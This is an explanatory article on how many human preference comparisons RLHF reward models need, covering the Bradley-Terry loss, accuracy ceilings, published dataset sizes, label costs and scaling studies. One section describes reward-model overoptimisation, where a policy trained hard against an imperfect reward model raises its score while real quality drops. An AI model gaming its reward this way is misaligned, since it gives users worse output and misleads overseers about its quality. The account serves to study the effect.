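# How much human preference data reinforcement learning from human feedback needs

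## What a preference comparison is and how a reward model learns from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for success but most people can tell a better attempt from a worse one, such as summarising an article or answering a question helpfully. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

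Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks, and it covered less than 1% of what the agents did. Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method to text, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it after instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and before reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, so no human preferences are needed.

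Human comparisons are expensive. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed thousands of hours of labellers' time for one summarisation dataset, and Lambert puts a smaller commercial data contract at about $500,000. So it matters how many comparisons a reward model needs, and how much another thousand would improve it.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

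Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" The policy, the language model being trained, writes two responses. Response A recommends blotting and cold water, and response B recommends scrubbing with hot water. A labeller reads both and picks A. One comparison is the stored record of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

Many labelling interfaces offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to A or B before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response is only the one the labeller preferred of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

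The number of comparisons can overstate how much independent judgement a dataset contains. For the InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a dataset of 36,000 pairs may cover only 1,000 prompts. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to keep all the pairs from a prompt in one training step.

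The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It reads the prompt and one response, and the number is that response's score. Training adjusts the model's weights so that the preferred response's score rises relative to the other response's.

No labeller takes part in the last step. The policy writes a response to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (most often proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues maximised this quantity:

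R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the current policy, π₀ is the model it started as, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. If training has made a response about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2, and with β at 0.05 the penalty lowers the response's score by 0.1. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its output close to the text the reward model was trained on, outside of which the reward model's scores mean little. Developers can then collect new comparisons between the improved policy's responses and repeat the process.

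Labels affect the policy only through the reward model, so a few thousand judgements can steer training on any number of unlabelled responses. Any error in the reward model can affect training on all of those responses too. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also needs comparisons, but it trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) covers both DPO and PPO.

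### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward model's scores work much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding 100 to every score would leave the gaps and the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

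The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the labeller did:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Say the reward model currently gives the cold-water answer 1.2 and the hot-water answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that 69% of labellers would pick A. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller picks A and 1.17 if the labeller picks B.

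The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label changes the gap between the two scores. It equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. Here the model gave A a probability of 0.69, so a vote for A widens the gap with strength 0.31, and a vote for B narrows it with strength 0.69. If the gap were 3, a vote for A would widen it with strength only 0.05. A label that the model can already predict teaches it almost nothing, and such labels make up a growing share of a random batch as the model improves.

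The same arithmetic means that a careless mistake on a clear-cut pair has the strongest effect on the reward model. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are. They recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the person could not compare.

### How researchers measure the result

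Validation accuracy is the share of comparisons held out from training on which the reward model scores the labeller's chosen response higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Accuracy takes little compute to measure, and most of the evidence on data size uses it, but it describes the reward model, not the policy.

The usual measure of how much training has changed the policy is the KL divergence from its starting point. This is the log ratio in the penalty above, averaged over the policy's own responses, and it is zero if the policy has not changed.

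Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy. It samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same benefit, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

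Overoptimisation happens when the policy is trained too hard against an imperfect reward model. The score keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off and then drops. Stiennon and colleagues saw this with human judges. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them so bad that the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Measuring the effect properly takes far more human labels than researchers are willing to buy, so Gao and colleagues used a large fixed reward model in place of human labellers. Its score, the "gold" reward, is treated as the true reward, and the smaller reward model trained on its labels is the proxy. How far the policy can move before the gold reward falls should depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) aims to work out that dependence.

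### Why accuracy has a ceiling below 100%

People disagree about which response is better, so no reward model can match every label. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. The average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.8 that A is preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.39. A model with that gap has nothing more to learn from labels on this pair, but it agrees with only 80% of them because it always ranks A first.

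Two labellers chosen at random both pick A with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and both pick B with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. The perfect model's 80% accuracy is 12 points above that agreement rate, even though the data contains no errors.

| Share of people who prefer A | Best possible accuracy | Chance that two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
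| 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

For a share p of at least one half, the difference between the last two columns is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is never negative. Intuitively, a labeller's vote is a noisy sample of opinion, while a good model estimates the opinion itself, so comparing two labellers counts the noise twice. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses a large set of simulations to argue against the common belief that the agreement rate limits what a model can reach.

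A real dataset mixes easy pairs with contested ones, so a single agreement rate gives only a range for the ceiling. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed roughly 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, labellers would split about 84 to 16 on each, and the ceiling would be 84%. If a little under half the pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, agreement and the ceiling would both be 73%. Any other mixture gives a ceiling between these two values, so the agreement rate is the lowest value the ceiling can take. These bounds assume that labellers are independent draws from one pool.

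The ceiling also depends on which pairs are compared. Two responses from the same strong policy are often close in quality, and people tend to disagree about close pairs. A reward model with 70% accuracy on such pairs may be better than one with 80% accuracy on pairs of one good answer and one very bad one. This makes accuracy figures from different datasets hard to compare. A small score gap between two responses is a rough sign that people will disagree, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses it as a baseline for finding such pairs.

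An 80/20 split in favour of A could mean several things. Everyone might lean towards A and pick it four times out of five. Or 80% of people might always want A and 20% always want B. Or 60% might want A while the other 40% have no preference and choose at random because they have to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous A-or-B labels is enough to distinguish these cases. Asking the same person twice can separate the first two. If the split is pure noise, people disagree with their own earlier answer 32% of the time, as often as with a stranger's, but if it is a lasting split between people, they never contradict themselves. Letting people abstain reveals the third case. The distinction matters for personalisation because noise would limit even a model of one person to 80% accuracy, whereas if the split is between people,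 a model given each person's side could be right every time.

### Falling returns and saturation

"Diminishing returns" can mean three things about preference data. The weakest claim is that each label adds less than the one before. A stronger claim is that each doubling of the dataset adds less than the previous doubling. The strongest is that improvement has stopped, and people often infer this from evidence that supports only the weakest claim.

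If a reward model's accuracy grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, each doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that reaches 65% accuracy on 8,000 comparisons and gains one point per doubling would reach 66% on 16,000. That is close to the rate Stiennon and colleagues measured on summaries.

| Comparisons | Accuracy | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per 1,000 labels added |
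|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 65% | | |
| 16,000 | 66% | 1 point | 0.125 points |
| 32,000 | 67% | 1 point | 0.063 points |
| 64,000 | 68% | 1 point | 0.031 points |
| 128,000 | 69% | 1 point | 0.016 points |

Each doubling of the number of labels adds the same improvement, so the value of a label halves with every row. The first extra point takes 8,000 labels and the fourth takes 64,000. A developer may well decide to stop at 64,000 for financial reasons, but a laboratory with a larger budget or cheaper labels could reasonably continue. The curve never levels off, although it appears to when the number of labels is plotted on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line.

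Accuracy has a ceiling, so it cannot grow logarithmically with the number of comparisons forever, but it could do so for a long time. At one percentage point per doubling, climbing from 65% to a ceiling of 80% would take fifteen doublings, or about 262 million comparisons. The gain per doubling could also shrink from the start. If each doubling closed a fifth of the remaining distance to 80%, successive doublings would add 3, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 points, so the model would keep improving, but by less each time.

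These curves are hard to tell apart by eye. If a reward model with a true accuracy of 70% is tested on 2,000 held-out comparisons, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is as large as the whole gain from doubling the data in the table. Testing the smaller-data and larger-data models on the same comparisons removes some of the noise, but in an experiment of this size the measured curve can easily look flat while the true curve is still rising.

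## How many comparisons published projects have used

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues wrote in *Personalisation within bounds* (March 2023) that most approaches train preference models, also called reward models, on fewer than 50,000 datapoints. They cited the InstructGPT paper and one from Anthropic as examples. Their paper is about language models that adapt to individual users, and they used the figure to show that learning from human feedback takes far less data than pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

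Both papers give dataset sizes that are correct as counts of prompts or conversations but too low as counts of comparisons, by a factor of about three for Anthropic's data and somewhere between four and twenty-four for InstructGPT's.

### Checking the two examples

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists 33,207 training prompts for the InstructGPT reward model. OpenAI's customers typed 26,584 of them into its online test page, and hired labellers wrote the other 6,623. Another 17,887 prompts were for validation, bringing the total to just over 51,000.

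The number of pairs these prompts produced depends on how many responses labellers ranked for each:

| Responses ranked | Pairs per prompt | Total pairs if every ranking had this length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 199,242 |
| 5 | 10 | 332,070 |
| 6 | 15 | 498,105 |
| 7 | 21 | 697,347 |
| 8 | 28 | 929,796 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,195,452 |

The team trained on all the pairs and reported an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts. If that means exactly ten times as many, it would fit rankings of about five responses per prompt, or about 330,000 pairs in total.

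The totals in the table are maximums because they assume that labellers put every response in a strict order. OpenAI encouraged labellers to tie responses of similar quality, but the loss function requires one preferred response in each pair. If the team dropped tied pairs, a ranking of four responses with one tie gave five usable pairs instead of six.

For the Anthropic paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. In one set of conversations the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The data came in three batches:

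| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The full dataset has 162,000 comparisons. Some parts of it, such as the red-teaming half or the first batch of helpfulness data, have fewer than 50,000. Most of the paper's experiments used the first two batches, which total 140,000.

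A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so the dataset covers around 40,000 conversations. Kirk and colleagues did not define "datapoint", so they may have been counting prompts and conversations, or looking at a single batch. Their broader point still holds, since even a million pairs is very little compared with pretraining data. But a team that planned for 50,000 comparisons based on this figure would have less than a third of what either project used.

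### What counts as one comparison

Converting everything to pairs makes the datasets easier to compare, but it overstates how much information the ones built from rankings contain. A labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C, so the third pair adds no new judgement. Information theory gives a rough correction. Four responses can go in 24 different orders, so a ranking of four conveys at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, yes-or-no answers, fewer than its six pairs. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of nine conveys at most about 18.5 yes-or-no answers, roughly half of its 36 pairs.

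By this count, InstructGPT's training rankings are equivalent to at most 150,000 to 610,000 independent comparisons. The real figure is probably lower, because a labeller who misreads a prompt gets many pairs in the same ranking wrong.

Other projects asked for less than a full ranking. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four responses and counted each choice as one comparison. It used 5,000 choices to train a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and 60,000 to train models to summarise text. Each choice shows that the winner beat three others but not how those three rank, so 60,000 choices give 180,000 pairs. A choice among four provides at most as much information as two yes-or-no answers, so the 60,000 choices provide at most as much as 120,000 such answers.

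The 60,000 labels include repeats, because the researchers sent 5% of the questions to five people each to measure how often labellers agreed. If that rate held throughout, every 100 questions produced 120 labels, so the 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 distinct questions.

The number of comparisons a team collects can also differ from the number it trains on. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated how strongly they preferred a response, and the team discarded comparisons with the weakest preference rating, so the workers made more judgements than the 162,000 in the dataset. For WebGPT, a 2021 model that answers questions by searching the web, OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained the final reward models on around 16,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 labels per game but trained the reward model on only the latest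 3,000 at any time, so that new labels would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed.

The number of comparisons needed can also depend on how much a labeller sees in each one. Christiano and colleagues found that longer video clips improved the reward model more per comparison, though less per frame. With single frames, they would have needed far more comparisons for the same result. Something similar presumably holds for text, where one judgement may cover two short summaries or two long essays.

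The quality of the labels also varies. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers partly on how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75%. Anthropic judged its crowdworkers on how well they wrote and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, hoping that variety would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Its researchers later found they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

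### Dataset sizes from 2017 to 2022

The table below adds OpenAI's 2020 project on summarising Reddit posts. In the "pairs" column, a choice among four options counts as three pairs, and a full ranking counts as all the pairs it contains.

| Year and project | Prompts | Comparisons, as pairs | Who labelled | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Christiano and colleagues, robots | None (video clips) | 700 per task | Contractors, with an author for two tasks | Moving a simulated robot |
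| 2017, Christiano and colleagues, Atari | None (video clips) | 5,500 per game | Contractors | Playing a video game |
| 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, style | About 4,200 | 15,000 | Scale AI workers | Continuing a story in a given style |
| 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, summaries | About 50,000 | 180,000 | Scale AI workers | Summarising Reddit posts and news |
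| 2020, OpenAI's summarisation project | Drawn from about 123,000 posts | 64,832 | Workers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | Summarising Reddit posts |
| 2021, WebGPT | At most 21,500 | 21,500 | Contractors | Answering questions with web sources |
| 2022, InstructGPT | 33,207 | 199,000 to 1.2 million | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Any request from a customer |
| 2022, Bai and colleagues | About 40,000 conversations | 162,000 | Crowdworkers, about 80% of the data from MTurk and the rest from Upwork | Open-ended conversation |

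Only two of the six language datasets, those for story style and WebGPT, have fewer than 50,000 comparisons when counted as pairs, so "most approaches" does not hold for this group. It may hold for a wider group, since all but one of these projects involved OpenAI, and a laboratory with a smaller budget would probably have collected less.

Projects with broader tasks have generally used more comparisons. Seven hundred were enough to teach a simulated robot to run, and a backflip took 900, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour. A system that has to handle any customer request needs examples of many kinds of request. But the later projects also had more money and larger models, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the budget.

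All of these counts date from 2022 or earlier, so they are useful for checking a claim made in early 2023 but do not describe current practice. Developers now release less about their data. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. Many teams new to RLHF use a model's judgements instead of human labels, and nobody outside the companies that make the latest models knows how much of each they use.

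Totals for later projects are also harder to interpret. Meta, for example, gathered the data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons between responses from the current model or a close relative, so they alternate between collecting data and training. A final total may therefore include comparisons between responses from a model that the developer replaced long ago.

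### How many labels came from each person

A small number of people supplied most of these labels. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data. If that share had held for all 162,000 comparisons, they would have made about 6,500 each on average. According to Kirk and colleagues, five contractors supplied half of WebGPT's data, an average of over 2,000 comparisons each. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors averaged about 830 training rankings each, or at least 5,000 pairs if they never ranked two responses as equal.

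Kirk and colleagues concluded that a model trained this way is already, in effect, personalised to its crowdworkers. That fairly describes whose preferences the reward model learned, although it learned them as a blend, without distinguishing between workers. An ordinary user also makes far fewer comparisons than a paid labeller. Someone who clicks on a preferred answer once a day would need almost 18 years to make 6,500 comparisons.

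### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues give the clearest cost estimate. Their contractors took three to five seconds per pair of clips, so 5,000 labels took about five hours. At the US minimum wage, that work would cost about $36, or 0.7 cents per label, though the contractors may have been paid a different rate.

A day of computing to train one Atari agent cost about $25. The labels cost about the same, so the researchers argued that there was little left to gain from making the method work with fewer labels. Their phrase "diminishing returns" referred to reducing the number of labels, not to adding more.

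Text takes much longer to judge than video clips. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project used thousands of hours of labelling for its 64,832 comparisons. Even if the total was only 2,000 hours, that is an average of nearly two minutes per comparison, about thirty times as long as for a pair of clips. At the minimum wage used for the Atari estimate, each comparison would cost about 22 cents, excluding any labelling companies' fees and the researchers' own time. At the same speed, one person would need more than 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, to make 50,000 comparisons.

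How a company pays workers also affects the data it gets. Anthropic found it easier to encourage careful conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, but workers on MTurk produced data much faster. When Anthropic began generating many samples for each response and showing only the best, the chat slowed down. The workers pointed this out and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate, so the price of a comparison depends partly on how long the model takes to reply.

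The $500,000 commercial contract that Lambert describes provides weekly deliveries for six weeks, but he does not say how many comparisons it buys. If it bought 50,000 usable comparisons, each would cost $10, more than a thousand times the price of an Atari comparison.

Each usable comparison costs more than the invoiced price, because buyers usually discard a larger share of the early batches while working out with the vendor what they want. Data also goes stale if the buyer can't train on it quickly. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model.

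These sums are still small compared with the cost of building a large language model. The InstructGPT team reported that its data collection and training together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on training GPT-3, the model it started from. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. For a company training models of that size, the price of another 50,000 comparisons may matter less than the weeks it takes to collect them.

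### What a dataset's size can show

The size of a successful project's dataset is an upper limit on how much data its result required. In the 2019 experiments, people preferred the cheerful continuations of a model trained on 5,000 choices to those of the original model 88% of the time. Getting the same result with the same kind of model therefore takes no more than 5,000 choices, and might take far fewer. People preferred a model trained on 20,000 choices to the 5,000-choice model only 52% of the time, so the extra 15,000 made little difference to that task.

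Most of the dataset sizes in the table were not backed by a test of that kind, and the teams often stopped where they did for practical reasons. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on 140,000 comparisons because the last batch was still coming in. The WebGPT team had collected many of its comparisons to evaluate different versions of the model, and reused them for training rather than waste them. In both projects, as in the 2020 summarisation work, the reward model's accuracy was still rising with more data, so none of these teams had found the point where more labels stop helping.

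The poor results of the 2019 summarisation models, which were trained on 60,000 choices, do not by themselves show that summarisation needs more choices than that. The models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Labellers liked the results better than summaries written by people, but not better than the first three sentences of the article.

A year later, OpenAI's next summarisation project used about the same number of labels but only about a third as many pairs. Its models wrote new summaries that people preferred to the human-written ones. The data alone doesn't explain the better results, because the 2020 models were also larger, with up to 6.7 billion parameters in the policy against 774 million. The researchers had also changed how they worked with labellers, training them, answering their questions and checking their work throughout, and the labellers came to agree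 with them on 77% of pairs. In 2019, labellers had matched the researchers' choice among four summaries only 46% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%, and the researchers matched each other about 60% of the time.

The 2019 researchers suspected that some labellers had treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise mistakes and did not mention copying, so a copied sentence was a safe choice. More labels of the same kind would presumably have taught the model to copy more reliably.

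## Experiments that vary the number of human labels

Researchers estimate how much more labels would help by training the same kind of reward model on datasets of different sizes and testing each version on comparisons it has not seen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published experiments like this with human labels between 2019 and 2023. The earliest evaluated the trained policies, and the rest measured the reward model's validation accuracy.

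The 2023 paper behind the figure of 50,000 datapoints also claims that preference data has decreasing marginal returns. Its evidence is an experiment in which Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Each extra label does add less than the one before, but the experiment does not show that the gain from each doubling of the dataset shrinks.

### What a doubling of the labels adds

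Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. The models ranged in size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

Going from 8,000 to 16,000 labels therefore gains 1.1 points for 8,000 labels, or 0.14 points per thousand. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 gains the same 1.1 points for 32,000 labels, or 0.034 points per thousand. These are averages over a whole doubling. At any one dataset size D, the slope of the curve is:

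1.1 / (D × ln 2) ≈ 1.59 / D points per label

With 8,000 labels already in hand, the next thousand add a little under 0.2 points. With 64,000 in hand, they add about 0.025.

Gaining one percentage point of accuracy takes about 7,300 labels in the first of those doublings and 29,100 in the last. At 22 cents per summary comparison, a rough estimate based on the minimum wage, those labels cost about $1,600 and $6,400. Whether a point is worth $6,400 depends on how much it improves the policy, which validation accuracy doesn't measure.

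The gain per doubling was larger than for the summaries in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's project on answering questions with web sources. The team trained reward models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters on varying fractions of about 16,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 points. Between 8,000 and 16,000 comparisons, that is 0.23 points per thousand, against 0.14 for the summaries. Doubling the number of parameters added only about 0.4 points, and the team described that trend as noisier.

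Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used less computation by measuring a reward model's accuracy repeatedly during a single pass through the data, instead of training a separate model for each dataset size. Halfway through 80,000 comparisons, a model has been trained on 40,000 of them once each, so its accuracy is roughly that of a model trained on a dataset of 40,000. They kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) fixed throughout. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which tends to improve the final model and would have made the last comparisons look more valuable than they were.

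They did this with seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. For the helpfulness comparisons, they fitted this formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would have an accuracy of 72%, and the other two terms adjust that figure for other values of P and D.

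Bai and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, and the choice changes the estimated gains by a factor of 2.3. With natural logarithms, doubling the data adds 1.04 points and doubling the model size adds 0.49. With base 10, the gains are 0.45 and 0.21. In machine learning papers, "log" usually means the natural logarithm, and a rough check supports that reading. For a 52-billion-parameter model that has seen a single human comparison, the formula gives an accuracy of about 55% with natural logarithms, which is close to guessing. With base 10 it gives 64%, which seems high for a model that has learned almost nothing from people. The check is weak because a fitted curve is unreliable that far outside its data. Anthropic had also first trained its reward models on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, so they may well have started above 50%.

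If the logarithm is natural, a 52-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy would rise from 68.4% with 10,000 comparisons to 71.5% with 80,000. That is almost the same slope as for the Reddit summaries, though the task, the labellers and the company were different.

The formula covers only helpfulness data. When the team mixed in the red-teaming comparisons, the trend became less regular, probably because the two kinds of conversation differ so much. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. So the gain per doubling applies only if the new labels are the same kind as the old ones.

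### Why the studies disagree about model size

The three sets of results have very different implications for a team choosing between more labels and a larger reward model. If doubling the data adds *a* points and doubling the model adds *b*, a model ten times larger adds as many points as 10^(b/a) times as many labels. For Anthropic's formula, *b/a* does not depend on the base of the logarithm.

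| Study | Human comparisons | Reward model parameters | Gain from doubling the labels | Gain from doubling the parameters | A tenfold larger model is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 43 times the labels |
| Nakano and colleagues, web answers | Up to 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 1.7 times the labels |
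| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | Up to about 91,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.0 points (natural log) | 0.5 points (natural log) | 2.9 times the labels |

The best clue to the conflict is that Bai and colleagues also trained their own reward models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, and the results looked quite different from those on the helpfulness data. Accuracy did not improve steadily with model size, and behaviour seemed to change sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. A formula with a single slope for model size can't describe a jump, so the fit did not carry over.

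They suggested that the jump might have to do with the model that wrote the summaries, which had about 6 billion parameters. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. A reward model much weaker than the model that wrote the summaries may be unable to detect the mistakes that make one summary worse than another, in which case more labels won't help it much.

OpenAI's seven reward models had between 160 million and 13 billion parameters, which is almost exactly the range in which Anthropic saw the change. The 1.8 points per doubling could therefore be an average of one large jump and slower growth on either side of it. Small models alone do not explain the result, because Anthropic's models were as small as 13 million parameters, and on the helpfulness comparisons model size still mattered less than data.

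Judging summaries may also require more careful reading, because the reward model has to check a couple of sentences against a long post. Meta's researchers, who reused this dataset for *Llama 2* (2023), counted an average of 336 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the prompt and 35 in the summary. In one test, Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters failed to prefer the original 7.1% of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion failed 2.8% of the time.

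The larger model also did better on news articles, which neither model had seen in training, agreeing with labellers on 66.5% of pairs against 62.4% for the smaller one. That is a gain of 4.1 points over about 2.4 doublings in size, or 1.7 points per doubling. The gains from size on this kind of task therefore continued well into the billions of parameters.

Model size mattered least for web answers, where the models were also larger to begin with. Going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters is 7.8 doublings, which adds only about 3 points at 0.4 points per doubling. Three model sizes are too few to show where in that range the gain occurred, and most of it could have come between the smallest model and the middle one.

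The three teams also gave their reward models different starting points. OpenAI began with models already trained to write summaries or web answers, while Anthropic's had gone through the extra stage of training on public comparisons. Nobody has separated the effect of the starting point from the effect of the task.

Most likely, a reward model has to be large enough to interpret the responses it scores, and beyond that size labels matter more than further increases in size. A team whose reward model already has tens of billions of parameters should probably give more weight to the web-answer and helpfulness results, which both favour collecting data. A larger reward model also costs more to score each response, whereas a team pays for a label once.

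### How often labellers agree

The accuracy figures should be compared with how often people agree on the same kind of data. Stiennon and colleagues reported that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2 points, but this figure applies only to pairs of summaries from a single 1.3-billion-parameter model. They chose these pairs because they had labelled more of them than of any other kind. On the same pairs, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. Given those margins, the labellers did not agree with the researchers measurably more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

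In the reward model's training data, labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time, so at least some of the disagreement seems to come from people overlooking things rather than from lasting differences in taste.

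OpenAI noted that the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on all the data, was beginning to approach the accuracy of a single human. More labels might still improve it, because labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, which puts the highest achievable accuracy between 72% and about 83%. At 1.1 points per doubling of the data, going from 72% to 83% would take about ten more doublings.

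Asking several people about the same pair gives a more reliable label. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. At their measured rate, tripling the number of comparisons would add about 1.7 points of accuracy. This gain is on a different scale from the rise in agreement, so it's unclear which use of three labels is better.

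Labels that labellers were less sure of improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but leaving them out made the model worse. Removing the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Their largest reward model, trained only on crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model could do this by averaging over thousands of noisy labels, but the test used only about 320 comparisons, so each percentage has a standard error of nearly 3 points and the difference may be due to chance.

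In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, labellers agreed with the researchers 38% of the time when choosing the most cheerful of four story continuations, and 46% of the time when choosing the best of four Reddit summaries. Yet the story task was the one that worked well with 5,000 labels, so low agreement on individual choices evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning a simple preference.

### Whether any curve levelled off

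OpenAI's experiments stopped at 64,000 comparisons for summaries and 16,000 for web answers, so neither could have found a plateau beyond those sizes. For *Llama 2*, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons covering helpfulness and safety. As new labels came in each week, its researchers trained reward models of several sizes on the growing set. Larger models were more accurate with a similar amount of data, and the researchers reported that performance "has not yet plateaued".

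Meta's result is the best evidence against an early plateau, but it mixes the effect of more labels with the effect of newer data. Meta collected each batch with the latest version of its chat model, so a larger dataset was also a more recent one. It held out 1,000 examples from every batch for testing. If the curves use this pooled test set, a reward model trained only on the early batches was tested partly on responses from later models, which were not in its training data. Some of the improvement may then have come from fresher data, and the same number of extra labels on old responses might have added less.

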